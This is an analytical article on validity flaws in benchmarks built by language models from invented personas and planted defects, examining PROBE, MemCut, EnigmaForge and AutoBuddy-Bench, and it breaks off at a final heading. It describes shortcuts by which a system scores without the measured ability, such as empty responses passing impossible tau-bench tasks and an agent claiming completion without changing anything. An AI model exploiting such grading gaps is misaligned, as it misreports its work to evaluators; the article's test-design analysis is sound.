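# Validity problems in benchmarks generated by LLM agents from simulated personas and planted defects

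## How a model-built test with a planted problem works

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track their progress. People used to write the tasks from scratch or take them from school exams and older benchmarks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, all published by the end of 2024, and found that 31.2% took at least some of their tasks from a language model.

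In some of these benchmarks, a language model invents a person and the documents that person would have on file, plants a problem in them, and records that problem as the correct answer. A second model, the one under test, receives the documents and has to find the problem. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, called PROBE, built from the emails, calendar entries and documents of simulated office workers. A high score should mean that a model can find problems in a set of documents, but whether it does depends on how the documents were generated.

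### From persona to grade

The generator is the language model, or team of model agents, that writes the test. Each test case it produces is an item, which consists of the material, the task and the recorded answer. The following invented item shows the usual order of the steps.

The generator starts with a persona, a person whose role and circumstances shape the rest of the test. For example, the persona might be Dana, who looks after a small museum's building. The generator then writes a world around her, with a director, a board, suppliers and a calendar. Next, it picks the planted defect, the problem that the tested model should find. The museum's cleaning contract renews for two years on 1 October unless the museum gives 90 days' notice. The last day to give notice is 3 July, but the board does not meet to choose a new cleaning firm until 15 July.

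The generator next splits the evidence between two documents, the contract with its notice clause and the invitation to the board meeting. Neither is alarming by itself. It then adds distractors, which are documents that look relevant but should not affect the answer, such as a newsletter, a thread about the café menu and the minutes of a staff meeting. The answer key records the correct answer, here that the notice date falls before the board meeting and Dana should send notice now. The model under test gets the whole file and a broad task, such as "find what needs Dana's attention". Because it replies in its own words, another language model, the judge, compares the reply with the key and grades it.

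Some builders leave less of this to a model. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI assistant really removes a secret from its memory when the user asks it to. All 456 secrets and the clues to them were designed by hand, and a model only phrased the dialogue. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides logic puzzles in invented letters and receipts. Ordinary code constructs each puzzle, and a model may write prose around the clue sentences but cannot alter them. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model. Code generates an entire fictional company, including the transcripts of its sales calls. These three are useful here because their builders ran checks that are difficult when a model generates more of the test.

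### Why builders invent the material

Privacy is the most obvious reason to use synthetic data. Testing an assistant that reads a person's whole mailbox requires a mailbox, and few people would publish theirs. Pasternak and colleagues cite this problem, along with the labour of annotating long files. The personas in *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer help unasked, are also synthetic, because scraped profiles could let someone identify the real people behind them. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) note in *SynAE* that companies' own records may be sensitive, proprietary or too sparse to test much with.

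Another reason to have a model write a test is cost. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had a model write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests for a fraction of what the original crowd workers had cost. Checking the questions reduces the saving. Because generated questions can be ambiguous, Gill and colleagues paid people 1,744 dollars for 1,242 answers and kept only the questions on which at least two of three people agreed.

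A generator can also produce new questions at any time. This helps because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then recall the answers. In EnigmaForge, making a new set takes only a new seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices.

The last attraction of a planted defect is that the correct answer is already known. Nobody can list every problem in a real mailbox without reading all of it, and two readers would probably produce different lists. Most of the difficulties below come from the convenience of knowing the answer in advance.

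### What the score has to support

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, here that a model has a stated ability. An ability can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which can. A benchmark gives only indirect evidence of an ability, so it needs an argument linking the score to that ability. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence for their argument.

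*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits the argument into two parts. A model should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability, and the grader should report success if and only if the model solved the task. The paper shows how this can fail in τ-bench, a customer-service test that was not written by a planted-defect generator. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the correct response is to refuse. A program that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

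Returning nothing was a shortcut, a way of getting the recorded answer without the reasoning the test should measure. Many shortcuts exploit an artefact, an unintended regularity that correlates with the right answer. Suppose the generator put exact dates in the two evidence documents in Dana's file and wrote "next week" and "soon" everywhere else. The exact dates would be an artefact, and a model that picked out the documents containing them and reported whatever looked wrong there would be using a shortcut.

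A file can also contain a real problem other than the planted one. Suppose the generator, for realism, added a line to the staff meeting minutes, a distractor, saying that the fire-alarm certificate ran out in May and that nobody has booked an inspection. A model that reports the certificate has found a real problem, arguably a worse one than the cleaning contract, but the judge marks it wrong. The item lacks uniqueness, the property that no answer other than the recorded one is defensible from the material shown.

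### Three requirements and a check for each

E stands for the evidence, R for everything else the model receives (the distractors, the task wording and any answer options), and k for the answer in the key. A sound item meets three requirements.

| Requirement | What has to hold | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | From E and the task, a careful solver reaches k. | Give solvers the evidence alone and see whether they reach k. |
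| Necessity | From R alone, no solver reaches k. | Removal test: delete the evidence, run the item again and see whether the answer changes. |
| Uniqueness | R, alone or combined with E, supports no answer other than k. | Blind search: solvers who have not seen k list every problem they find, and a person decides which are defensible. |

Sufficiency is the easiest to test. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model all the clues to each secret, it recovered 96 to 99% of the secrets. If it had recovered only 60%, many low scores on the full test would have reflected missing clues. Gruenbaum and colleagues recompute each answer using only the records an agent can open, and drop the question if the result differs from the answer key. This catches answers that appear in the builder's notes but not in the company's files.

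To test whether the clues were necessary, Zhang and colleagues deleted them along with the messages that state the secret, and recovery fell to 0%. Recovery was also 0% when the model saw only the question and its four options. These are partial-input tests, which withhold essential material and check whether the model still scores above chance, a method with a longer history in human-written tests. Blind guessing among four options would normally give 25%, but here the model could decline to answer, and a success counted only if it chose correctly under two orderings of the options. Both zeros come from one fairly small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, so a stronger model might still score above 0%.

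A removal test must delete enough evidence that the answer can no longer be inferred. Each secret in MemCut has about eight clue messages, which form an average of sixteen minimal combinations that reveal it. A deletion works only if it removes every message that states the secret and at least one clue from every combination. When Zhang and colleagues deleted only the messages that state the secret, a model given the surviving traces still recovered 85 to 99% of the secrets. A builder who deletes one document from a file with redundant evidence will see no change in the answer, and may wrongly conclude that the item has a shortcut. *SMMBench* (2026), a test of memory across text, images and tables, uses a stricter version in which every piece of evidence must be necessary. A model sees the evidence with one piece missing and must reply "No" if the answer is no longer uniquely determined.

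Even a thorough removal test misses artefacts inside the evidence itself. Deleting Dana's contract and the board invitation also deletes their telltale exact dates. The answer changes, as it should, so the test does not expose the shortcut. EnigmaForge has a related weakness. Eisner certifies that every clue is necessary, but a simple program that only copies out the directly stated facts scores 0.737, on a scale where 1 means that it recovered every fact and added no false ones. Eisner therefore also reports a stricter measure, which credits a model's final action only when the model has worked out the whole puzzle correctly.

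Uniqueness is the hardest of the three to check because it means searching for things nobody wrote down. Eisner replaces the search with a proof. Each puzzle is a set of variables, such as whose mark a crate carries, and constraints that relate them. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical constraints. Eisner gives it the puzzle's constraints plus one requiring the solution to differ from the intended one. If no assignment satisfies them all, the intended solution is the only one.

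That settles the matter for the constraints, but the tested model reads prose. In Eisner's worked example, one constraint is that a consignment tag carries Juno's mark. The model receives this as a remark that nothing in the record states it, followed by "the absence is itself the record". A careful reader could take that as no evidence, and Eisner's certificate shows that the puzzle has a second solution without this clue. The same example contains two distractors suggesting that somebody never paid a harbour fee. The task is to work out what the record requires the reader to figure out, and the unpaid fee is a plausible answer. EnigmaForge grades only the puzzle's variables and the final action, so the fee is not part of the key, but it would be a rival answer if a judge graded responses against a free-text key.

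Era by Eon has a similar gap. One question is what service credit a customer is "actually owed". The contract record shows 0%. On a recorded call, a salesperson promises five points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen, and adds that this is not in the contract paperwork yet. The key is 15%. Gruenbaum and colleagues require that the data allow exactly one answer "under the rule that the key uses", and the data meet that requirement. But a lawyer might still defend 0% by arguing that a salesperson's unwritten promise does not bind the company. Recomputing the key confirms the arithmetic but does not test the choice of rule.

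### What planting a defect proves

The usual defence of the answer key is that the defect is in the file because the generator put it there. This is mostly right, as long as the generator carried out its plan, but it establishes only that the file contains at least one problem. The grading is sound only if the file contains exactly one problem worth reporting, and the text that the generator wrote without a plan may contain others. A model asked for realistic office email may well write about late replies, missing signatures and double-booked rooms, because these are common in office email. None of them go into the key. Instructing the generator to keep the planted defect out of the distractors does not help much, since this excludes only that one problem.

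Asking for the most serious problem in a file is a reasonable task, since real files also contain many problems. But the answer key would then have to rank the problems in the file, including the accidental ones, and a generator that records only what it planted doesn't provide that ranking.

Planting a defect also does little to establish how hard it is to find. The generator writes evidence and distractors under different instructions, which can leave different traces in length, tone or the number of names. Generated text can also follow its instructions closely and still make an easy test. In the study by Gill and colleagues, researchers often judged the generated material to fit the guidelines better than the human originals, yet most of the models tested scored higher on it. On one of the two tests, GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written questions and 84.8 on the generated ones. Gill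 and colleagues suspect that the cause is systematic patterns in the generated text, or less variety than in human writing.

### How two faults can cancel

To illustrate how these faults affect a score, suppose a hypothetical model has a true ability of 0.60, meaning that it solves 60% of flawless items.

Suppose 20% of the items have a shortcut that always works. The model solves all of these and 60% of the others, so it scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.68. Now suppose instead that 20% of the items have a second valid answer that gets no credit, and that the model gives this answer for half of the items it solves in that group. It then gets credit for only 30% of the group and scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.54. If 10% of the items have the shortcut and a different 20% have the second answer, the score is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.58.

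That last figure looks excellent. It is two points away from the truth, on a test in which 30% of the items are defective. With a true ability a, a share s of items with shortcuts and a share r with a second answer, the general formula is

score = a + s(1 − a) − ra/2.

Shortcuts add the middle term, and rival answers subtract the last term. At an ability of 0.60, the two terms cancel when s is three quarters of r, for example when s is 15% and r is 20%.

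The cancellation holds at only one level of ability. On the same test with 10% shortcuts and 20% rival answers, a model with no ability scores 0.10 and a perfect one scores 0.90. A model with a true ability of 0.30 scores 0.34, so the true gap of 0.30 between it and the model with no ability shrinks to 0.24. These figures assume that every model spots the shortcuts equally often. If some models spot them more often than others, the ranking can change as well.

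A builder cannot see any of this from a single total, because the formula has three unknowns. The checks can supply two of them. A builder who has found shortcuts in 10% of the items and rival answers in 20%, and who knows how often solvers pick the rival, can work backwards from the total of 0.58 and recover 0.60.

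## PROBE: problems hidden in an invented employee's files

PROBE's items have the same parts as Dana's museum file but are much larger. An average item runs to about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a novel. The tested model has to find the few documents that reveal a problem, describe the problem and choose an action that would resolve it. Pasternak and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2025 with 1,000 items. They also published the generator's prompts and one persona's world with its planted defect, so outsiders can check much of the construction against the three requirements.

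### How the generator builds an item

The generator starts from a persona, which is a LinkedIn profile with a job title, an employer and a short professional summary. The benchmark uses 235 personas, so each supplies about four items. GPT-4.1 was the main generator, but the full benchmark mixes files from three models because GPT-5 scored much higher on files from its own model family.

The generator uses the profile to invent what Pasternak and colleagues call a world model, which covers the persona's colleagues and clients, working habits, current priorities, recurring difficulties and place in the company. The generator also writes the planted defect, which PROBE calls a bottleneck and defines as critically important to the persona, actionable, and identifiable from a finite set of documents. The prompt instructs the generator to describe the bottleneck in two or three sentences that name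 people from the world model and mention particular documents, meetings or deadlines.

The generator next writes the evidence documents, usually about four. It uses one prompt to plan how to divide the story among them and others to produce the emails, calendar entries and reports. In a review step, a model rates the evidence from 1 to 10 and checks for stray mentions of the persona's other bottlenecks. About 75 distractors bring the total to between 70 and 81 documents. The generator also writes 24 to 27 actions that the persona could take, such as sending a reminder or moving a meeting, and is instructed to make exactly one of them solve the bottleneck.

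The answer key therefore exists before any of the documents. It is a plan for the file, and no step in the pipeline examines the finished file to list the problems it contains.

### The scores from October 2025

PROBE gives each model three scores. The search score compares the documents the model lists as evidence with the real evidence documents. Precision is the share of listed documents that are evidence, recall is the share of the evidence documents that the model listed, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

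For identification, a judge compares the model's description of the problem with the key. The essential details are who is blocked, who is blocking them, what work is held up and the root cause. A description scores 1 if every detail is right, 0.5 if only the essential ones are, and 0 if any essential detail is wrong, missing or too vague.

For execution, choosing the wrong action scores 0. If the action is right, the judge awards 1, 0.5 or 0 for its parameters, such as the recipient and text of a reminder.

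| Model | Search (F1) | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

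These figures are out of date, since much newer models have replaced all nine. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE but tests newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, on its own 400 scenarios, so its results do not show how those models would do on PROBE.

Because of the half marks, an identification score of 0.43 could mean that a model got 43% of the items fully right and the rest wrong, or that it got 86% half right and the rest wrong. Pasternak and colleagues present an execution score of 0.40 as the best end-to-end performance, but a model can earn execution credit without finding the right documents or describing the problem correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.19 on execution and 0.04 on identification. Pasternak and colleagues found that it described problems in generic terms, so its low identification score partly reflects vagueness. ReWOO, an agent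 framework that plans all its searches in advance, scored 0.01 on identification and 0.11 on execution, where guessing among 25 actions would earn at most 0.04.

The identification scores are also odd. Five models score 0.42 or 0.43, although their search scores run from 0.19 to 0.65. GPT-OSS-20b does even worse at search. Its precision is 0.05, about what it would get by picking documents at random, since about four of the 79 documents are evidence. Yet it scores 0.26 on identification.

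One likely reason is that these models were given the whole file, regardless of which documents they later listed as evidence. Listing evidence means copying codes such as "document_fb96fa16", and a small model may understand a document but still get its code wrong. Another likely reason is that a single evidence document may reveal most of the problem. Pasternak and colleagues wanted models to combine several sources, but every prompt that produces evidence includes the full description of the bottleneck, so the generator can easily repeat all of it in one document.

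The plateau at 0.43 could also come from flaws in the items. If many of the keys are ambiguous, or many of the files contain a rival problem, better models will stop improving at about the same score. Comparing the five models item by item would show whether they mostly fail on the same items. If they do, those items should be checked first for these flaws.

### Connor Smith's incompatible file

The persona printed in the paper is Connor Smith, a manager who advises on mergers and acquisitions at PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. He needs a valuation report for a review on Monday, and it depends on data from Sophie Laurent's team at an outside analytics firm. The data arrived in SAS, a format for statistical software, instead of Excel. Connor opened an IT support ticket to convert the file but has had no response after three days.

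Connor can choose from 26 actions. The printed item does not mark which one is correct, but "escalate_technical_support_ticket" fits best. In a real office he would probably also ask Sophie's team to re-export the data as an Excel file, which might take them a few minutes. The world model describes Sophie as someone he raises data quality problems with. No action covers this request. The nearest is a message to a client liaison about outstanding information, but Sophie is a supplier and has already sent the data. Another action requests access to new analytics tools, which might open a SAS file, though nothing in the item confirms that they would.

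The obvious rival remedy doesn't harm the scoring, because no model can choose it. This is an advantage of a closed list, and the error analysis suggests that it holds fairly generally. When a model identified the bottleneck but failed on execution, it had chosen the wrong action in only 9 to 11% of cases. Missing or badly filled parameters were far more common. If many lists contained several equally good actions, the models should have chosen actions not marked correct more often. However, a high score shows only that a model can pick the best of 26 prepared options and fill in its details, and Connor might need an assistant that thinks of calling Sophie.

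"Exactly one action" is still only an instruction, and the printed item suggests that the generator did not follow every instruction. For hard items like this one, the prompt also forbids keywords from the bottleneck in the correct action's name and description. The escalation action mentions "an unresolved technical support ticket", which nearly restates the key. The generator therefore broke the keyword rule if this is the keyed action, or the rule about exactly one solution if it isn't, because the item then has an unkeyed action that would work. A smaller mismatch in the world model is that Connor has 17 relationships, while the printed prompt calls for 8 to 12 for a hard persona. Pasternak and colleagues may have used a different version of that prompt for this item, but then the printed instructions are a weaker guide to what the generator did.

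The action list may also offer a shortcut. Each action comes with preconditions, and most of Connor's are mundane, such as an available meeting room or a current list of team members. Four describe something left outstanding:

- a reconciliation of time records, after an earlier request
- a request to the central finance team that got no response
- a delayed reply about client information
- a support ticket that has been open too long

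A model could read the list first and then search the file for these four situations. If the keyed action is one of the four, a model that guessed among them without opening a document would be right a quarter of the time, compared with about 4% for a guess among all 26. Working backwards from the list still takes some reading, but it is a different task from searching for unspecified problems, the first ability that PROBE sets out to measure. A partial-input test, in which models get the world model and the actions but none of the documents, would show how often they still choose the keyed action. One printed item is not enough to show how common the pattern is.

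Identification is hard to score for a separate reason. The judge has to check who is blocking Connor and what the root cause is, but the key is a single sentence that includes both the supplier's wrong format and the IT department's silence. One model might answer that the supplier caused the delay by sending a SAS file, while another might blame IT for leaving the ticket unanswered. Both have found the planted defect, but a strict judge could give either of them 0 for naming the wrong blocker.

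### Other problems in the same file

Connor has more serious problems in the world model than the one about a file format. His relationship with Olivia Green, a client at a bank, is tense because of a delayed regulatory approval. Julia Becker, a private equity client, has challenged his team's fees on a major sale. Ben Carter, who reports to him, is struggling with a heavy workload. None of these problems is in the answer key. A model that reported the delayed approval as Connor's most important problem would score 0, because the rubric has no grade for a valid problem that nobody planted.

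These tensions can also appear in the documents. The prompt for distractor emails describes each relationship, so it may mention Olivia's delayed approval just before requesting ordinary correspondence with her. It includes an instruction to avoid the listed bottlenecks, but going by the key alone, the approval is not one of them. Pasternak and colleagues define a distractor as any document that does not convey the planted bottleneck, so an email reporting that the regulator has rejected Olivia's deal would qualify. They assume that each evidence document points to only one bottleneck, but they make no similar assumption about distractors.

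This probably happens less often than the definition allows, for two reasons. The prompts call for status updates, social events, training and "non-critical planning", and most documents of that kind should be dull. A bottleneck must also be actionable, and none of Connor's 26 actions would obtain a regulator's approval or settle a dispute over fees, so a careful solver can reject both of those problems. But this does not rule out every rival. Connor could respond to Ben's workload by requesting extra resources, which is one of the 26 actions, so an email about Ben missing deadlines would describe a serious problem with a matching action.

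Even a low rate of accidental problems could affect many items. If each distractor independently had a 1% chance of containing a problem as serious as the planted one, 53% of items with 75 distractors would contain at least one such accidental problem. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and it could be well below 1%. A reader could estimate it by checking a random sample of distractors for problems that a reasonable employee would want to know about.

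The same uncertainty affects Pasternak and colleagues' experiment on the number of distractors. They generated 100 items at each of three levels (50, 75 and 100 distractors) and tested three models. With 50 distractors, the models performed about equally well. With 100, search F1 was 0.377 for GPT-5, 0.293 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.256 for Claude Sonnet 4. Pasternak and colleagues plausibly conclude that reasoning becomes harder as models have to rule out more irrelevant material. But adding distractors also makes a rival problem more likely. At the hypothetical rate of 1% per distractor, the share of items with at least one rival would rise from 39% with 50 distractors to 63% with 100. Separating the two effects would require checking that the added documents are irrelevant.

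Some answers counted as errors may also have described real problems other than the planted one. Across five models, a wrong root cause appeared in 65 to 85% of identification errors. Pasternak and colleagues explain that this category includes both models that found the possible cause but misidentified the bottleneck and models that never found the cause. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.43 and gave a wrong root cause in 65% of its errors. Assuming no half marks, it failed on 57 items in every 100 and gave a wrong root cause in about 37 of them. If a quarter of those 37 answers described a real and equally serious problem, its score should have been about 0.52. The quarter is invented, but it could be estimated by reading a few dozen of the rejected answers.

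### Traces of how the documents were made

A model might also find the evidence too easily by noticing how it differs from the distractors. The prompts specify 200 to 400 words for an evidence email and 150 to 300 for a distractor email. If the generator had followed these limits and spread the lengths evenly, half of the evidence emails would have been longer than every distractor email, and a program could have found them by counting words.

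The finished files probably differ from what the prompts specify. An average item has about 1,360 tokens per document, or roughly 1,000 words, which is more than the 400 to 800 words the prompts allow even for distractor reports. Some of those tokens belong to the world model and to formatting, but later steps probably also lengthened many of the documents. Pasternak and colleagues also intended the distractors to be about as long as the evidence. The word limits are therefore a reason to measure the finished emails, but they do not demonstrate an artefact.

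Tone is another possible cue, because the evidence has to convey an urgent problem while the distractor topics are routine. Pasternak and colleagues anticipated this and added a step that rewrites distractors with more names, dates and numbers and with "urgency or importance markers". This should make it harder to find the evidence by looking for words like "urgent", but it also makes the distractors more likely to contain a problem that rivals the planted one. For example, a harmless email about annual training would become evidence of a problem if the generator added that the deadline is tomorrow and half the team has not enrolled.

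The evidence documents may also stand out as a group. They belong to one story, so they are likely to repeat the same report title, ticket number and names. The distractor prompts call for varied topics and senders. If few distractors belong to a continuing story, a program could find the evidence by looking for the largest set of documents that share an unusual phrase. This method would work much less well on real mailboxes because they contain many long threads.

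Pasternak and colleagues looked for artefacts by giving GPT-5 five items and telling it to favour patterns in the data over reasoning. They repeated this after each round of data generation and produced the final benchmark only once GPT-5 could solve none of the sampled items from artefacts alone. Few benchmark builders include such a search during construction, and this one may well have removed some crude giveaways. But five items are too few to rule out common shortcuts. If the items were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a shortcut that works on up to 45% of all items (1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45). With zero successes in 59 items, the upper limit would fall to 5%.

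Repeating the search until it finds no shortcut weakens the evidence further. Suppose a shortcut works on 30% of the items and the changes between rounds don't affect it. A fresh sample of five items would still miss it 17% of the time, and at least one of four such samples would miss it 52% of the time.

A larger search would take little work, since the benchmark has roughly 4,300 evidence documents and 75,000 distractors. A researcher could train a simple program on document length, urgent wording and repeated phrases, using the files of half the personas, and test it on the other half. If the program found the evidence no better than chance, that would support PROBE much more strongly than the five items do.

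### People and the judge

Pasternak and colleagues also gave the task to three people, all with at least a master's degree, who worked for four hours each and completed 26 items between them. Their average search F1 was 0.30, they never identified a bottleneck, and their execution score of about 0.06 was close to chance. They spent an average of 28 minutes on each item, but reading about 80,000 words at an ordinary pace takes more than five hours, so they cannot have read most of the material. This makes their results a poor baseline for judging GPT-5's 0.42 on identification. The scores show that the task is too laborious for a person in that time, which supports automating it, but they provide little evidence about whether the keys are right.

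The annotators also judged whether the documents and actions were realistic, and found none of the samples unrealistic. This suggests that the material looks realistic, but it doesn't show whether the planted problem is the only one there. Checking that would require giving the annotators time to read the file and asking what other problems they noticed.

People could check sufficiency much faster. The four or so evidence documents in an item total about 4,000 words, which a person can read in about 15 minutes. If careful readers of those documents alone often missed the recorded answer, even a perfect solver would score below 1, and a model's score of 0.43 would be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. This test would not check uniqueness, because removing the distractors also removes any rival problems they contain.

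To check the judge, two people graded 50 of GPT-4.1's outputs on identification and parameters. They agreed with each other 84% of the time, and the judge agreed with them about 80% of the time, so it applied the rubric nearly as consistently as a second person would have. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two graders who each passed 43% of the responses at random would agree on 51% of them. The sample also came from only one model, so it can't show whether the judge treats DeepSeek-R1's generic descriptions as a person would. The difference between 0.42 and 0.43 is meaningless given this much disagreement, and it is smaller than the sampling error of up to 1.6 points on 1,000 items.

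Agreement between the judge and human graders also does not test the answer key, because both compare responses with the same recorded answer. If a file contains a second serious problem and a model names that one, both will correctly report that its answer does not match the key. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests AI on work for regulated firms, describes a wrong answer key as the one kind of error that no later verification can detect. A fixed program with no language model produces most of its test documents, so the recorded facts go directly into the text. In PROBE, the facts pass through a generator that also invents everything around them.

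Pei and colleagues rely more on people. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built their scenarios, but two reviewers audited each one for its evidence, its timing and whether the assistant could feasibly help, and a third settled disagreements. Human annotators then judged 8,000 responses on whether the help was useful, well timed and supported by the evidence. An annotator can accept a good response that the generator did not specify, which PROBE's identification judge cannot do. The grading is laborious, since it took 20 annotators and must be repeated for every new model. Each response also received only one verdict, so one annotator's opinion decides whether it counts as a success.

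## AutoBuddy-Bench and OrgForge: answers computed from a simulated company

A builder can also simulate a company's events as structured records, compute the right answer from those records and a stated rule, and only then have a model write the documents. When the builder instead chooses a problem first and has a model write documents around it, as in PROBE, the answer key is a plan that the documents may not carry out. A computed key always agrees with the records, but the documents may still give a reader a different impression of events, and a reader may dispute the rule.

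*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in AutoBuddy-Bench, a test from Microsoft. An AI assistant searches an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, lists the work the employee owes other people, and does it. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) describes a simulator that produces a company's documents and a log of the events behind them, which others can use to build tests.

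### Three training runs

Chen and colleagues explain their method with the example of a research lab choosing which of three finished training runs to promote. The lab compares runs only if they used the same training data. Run B has the lowest loss, a measure of a model's error, but it used more data, so the right choice is Run A, the best of the comparable runs.

Code derives this answer by applying the rule to the stored facts. The obvious shortcut, sorting the runs by loss, gives Run B, which is wrong. A removal test would also be easy here. The builder could change one field so that Run B used the same data as the others, recompute the answer key, and check that the tested model switches to Run B. In a file written around a planted defect, the same change would require rewriting several documents.

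A computed answer can be correct even when the agent has no way to find it. If the engineer could not open any document that mentions the lab's rule, Run B would be the sensible choice and the key would be unfair. Chen and colleagues therefore specify which evidence the employee can read in each task. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) report finding this fault in their own simulated company. One early question required agents to match recorded calls with customers through an internal identifier that the call software never displays, so no agent could have reached the answer, even though the key was correct. The team caught the fault by reading each fact back through the software that the agents use.

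### From dated events to a workspace

AutoBuddy-Bench stores its company as a temporal graph, a network of people, projects, documents and business records in which facts have start and end dates. A program can look up the state of the company on any day, including who held which job and who could open which file.

A language model first expands a short description of the company into a fuller profile. The generator then creates dated jobs and access rights, followed by experiments, transactions and requests between colleagues. Finally, it represents the company as mailboxes, chats, calendars and file libraries, and a language model writes the documents. The generator links every document referenced by a task to an exact revision and the underlying data, and rejects the whole build if a link is missing. The customer-support, sales, finance and personnel software comes from an earlier benchmark,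 described in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026).

Before any agent runs, an automatic acceptance check confirms that the task set is large and covers every task type. It also confirms that each task has a required output, and that each request states what its answer depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update. The check would not catch two requests that seem to conflict, or a model-written report that accidentally gives the employee something to do.

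The world that Chen and colleagues tested covers six months and contains 120 tasks for 44 employees. Of these tasks, 54 require the employee to write or update a document, 49 require changes to business records, and the other 17 are research decisions and headcount reports.

### A hidden label on every record

Each email, chat message, calendar entry and file has a hidden label that shows whether it contains an open request to this employee, a request somebody has already answered, a request to a colleague, or only background. The agent lists the tasks it finds and cites records as evidence. A program counts a task as found if the agent cites the message that contains the request, so the test needs no judge. When the agent lists something else, the labels show what kind of mistake it made.

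PROBE has nothing comparable, and a model that reports a real but unplanned problem there gets the item wrong. In AutoBuddy-Bench, 17 models produced 1,663 false positives over three runs each. After rounding, 60% of these reopened a request that the employee had already answered, 28% took on a colleague's request, and 13% cited only background. A reader can check the first two kinds, because the workspace contains the reply or shows whom the sender was addressing. An unplanned real task would most likely fall into the third group, which has a little over 200 cases. Even if all of these were real tasks, about 87% of the false positives would still be mistakes, assuming the labels are right. Chen and colleagues do not report having people check the labels.

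Citing a message shows only that the agent noticed it. GPT-5.6 Sol found a chat request for a list of failed computing jobs, but its task description omitted the requirement to send the answer by email. The task still counted as found. The agent then sent the correct list by chat and scored 0 for execution.

False positives also have no effect on the end-to-end score, because the agent carries out only the tasks that match the key. Grok 4.7 reopened 68 answered requests per run and still came fourth. In a real office, an assistant that made this error might send out all the finished work again.

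### Grading what changed

To grade execution, a program compares the workspace before and after the agent's session rather than relying on the agent's claim to have finished. An email counts only if it reached the recipients' mailboxes, and a document counts only if its content or audience changed. For business systems, every named record must end in the required state, no unrelated record may change, and the requester must get an email about it.

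An agent that changes nothing but reports that the work is done can still earn partial credit on 57 of the 120 tasks (54 about documents and three about restarting failed jobs). Scores on these tasks consist of 0.5 for including the required facts, 0.2 for completing the action, 0.2 for reading the relevant records and 0.1 for reporting the right status. GPT-5.4 mini once scored 0.27 this way. An agent could in principle earn up to 0.3 this way on each of the 57 tasks, or 0.14 averaged over all 120, compared with the weakest model's total of only 0.23.

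Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, describe two controls that would expose this kind of fault. On each of their 300 tasks in business software, an agent that did nothing scored zero and replaying the stored solution earned full marks. Chen and colleagues report neither control. An agent that lists no tasks would score zero on AutoBuddy-Bench, so a useful do-nothing control there would be an agent that reads the right records, reports success and changes nothing.

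### Results for 17 models

All 17 models ran inside the same agent program. The end-to-end score is the average execution score over all gradable tasks, with a task that the agent never found counting as zero. These are eight of the 17 models:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Execution | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
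| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Weak models lose credit mostly by missing tasks. Haiku 4.5 missed about 60 of the 120 tasks in each run. The strongest models find nearly all the tasks and lose most of their credit when carrying them out, especially in business systems, where the top five earned 0.45 to 0.56 per task.

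Scores varied little between repeated runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of at most 0.059. But every run used the same simulated company, so this doesn't measure how much the scores depend on that company. If the 120 tasks were independent draws, the sampling error on a score of 0.70 would be about eight points either way, and it could be larger because many tasks are variants of a few types. Gruenbaum and colleagues, who also tested on one company, found that only three of 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. A two-point lead for Opus 5.5 over Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence that it is better at office work in general.

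### Requests that look like a contradiction

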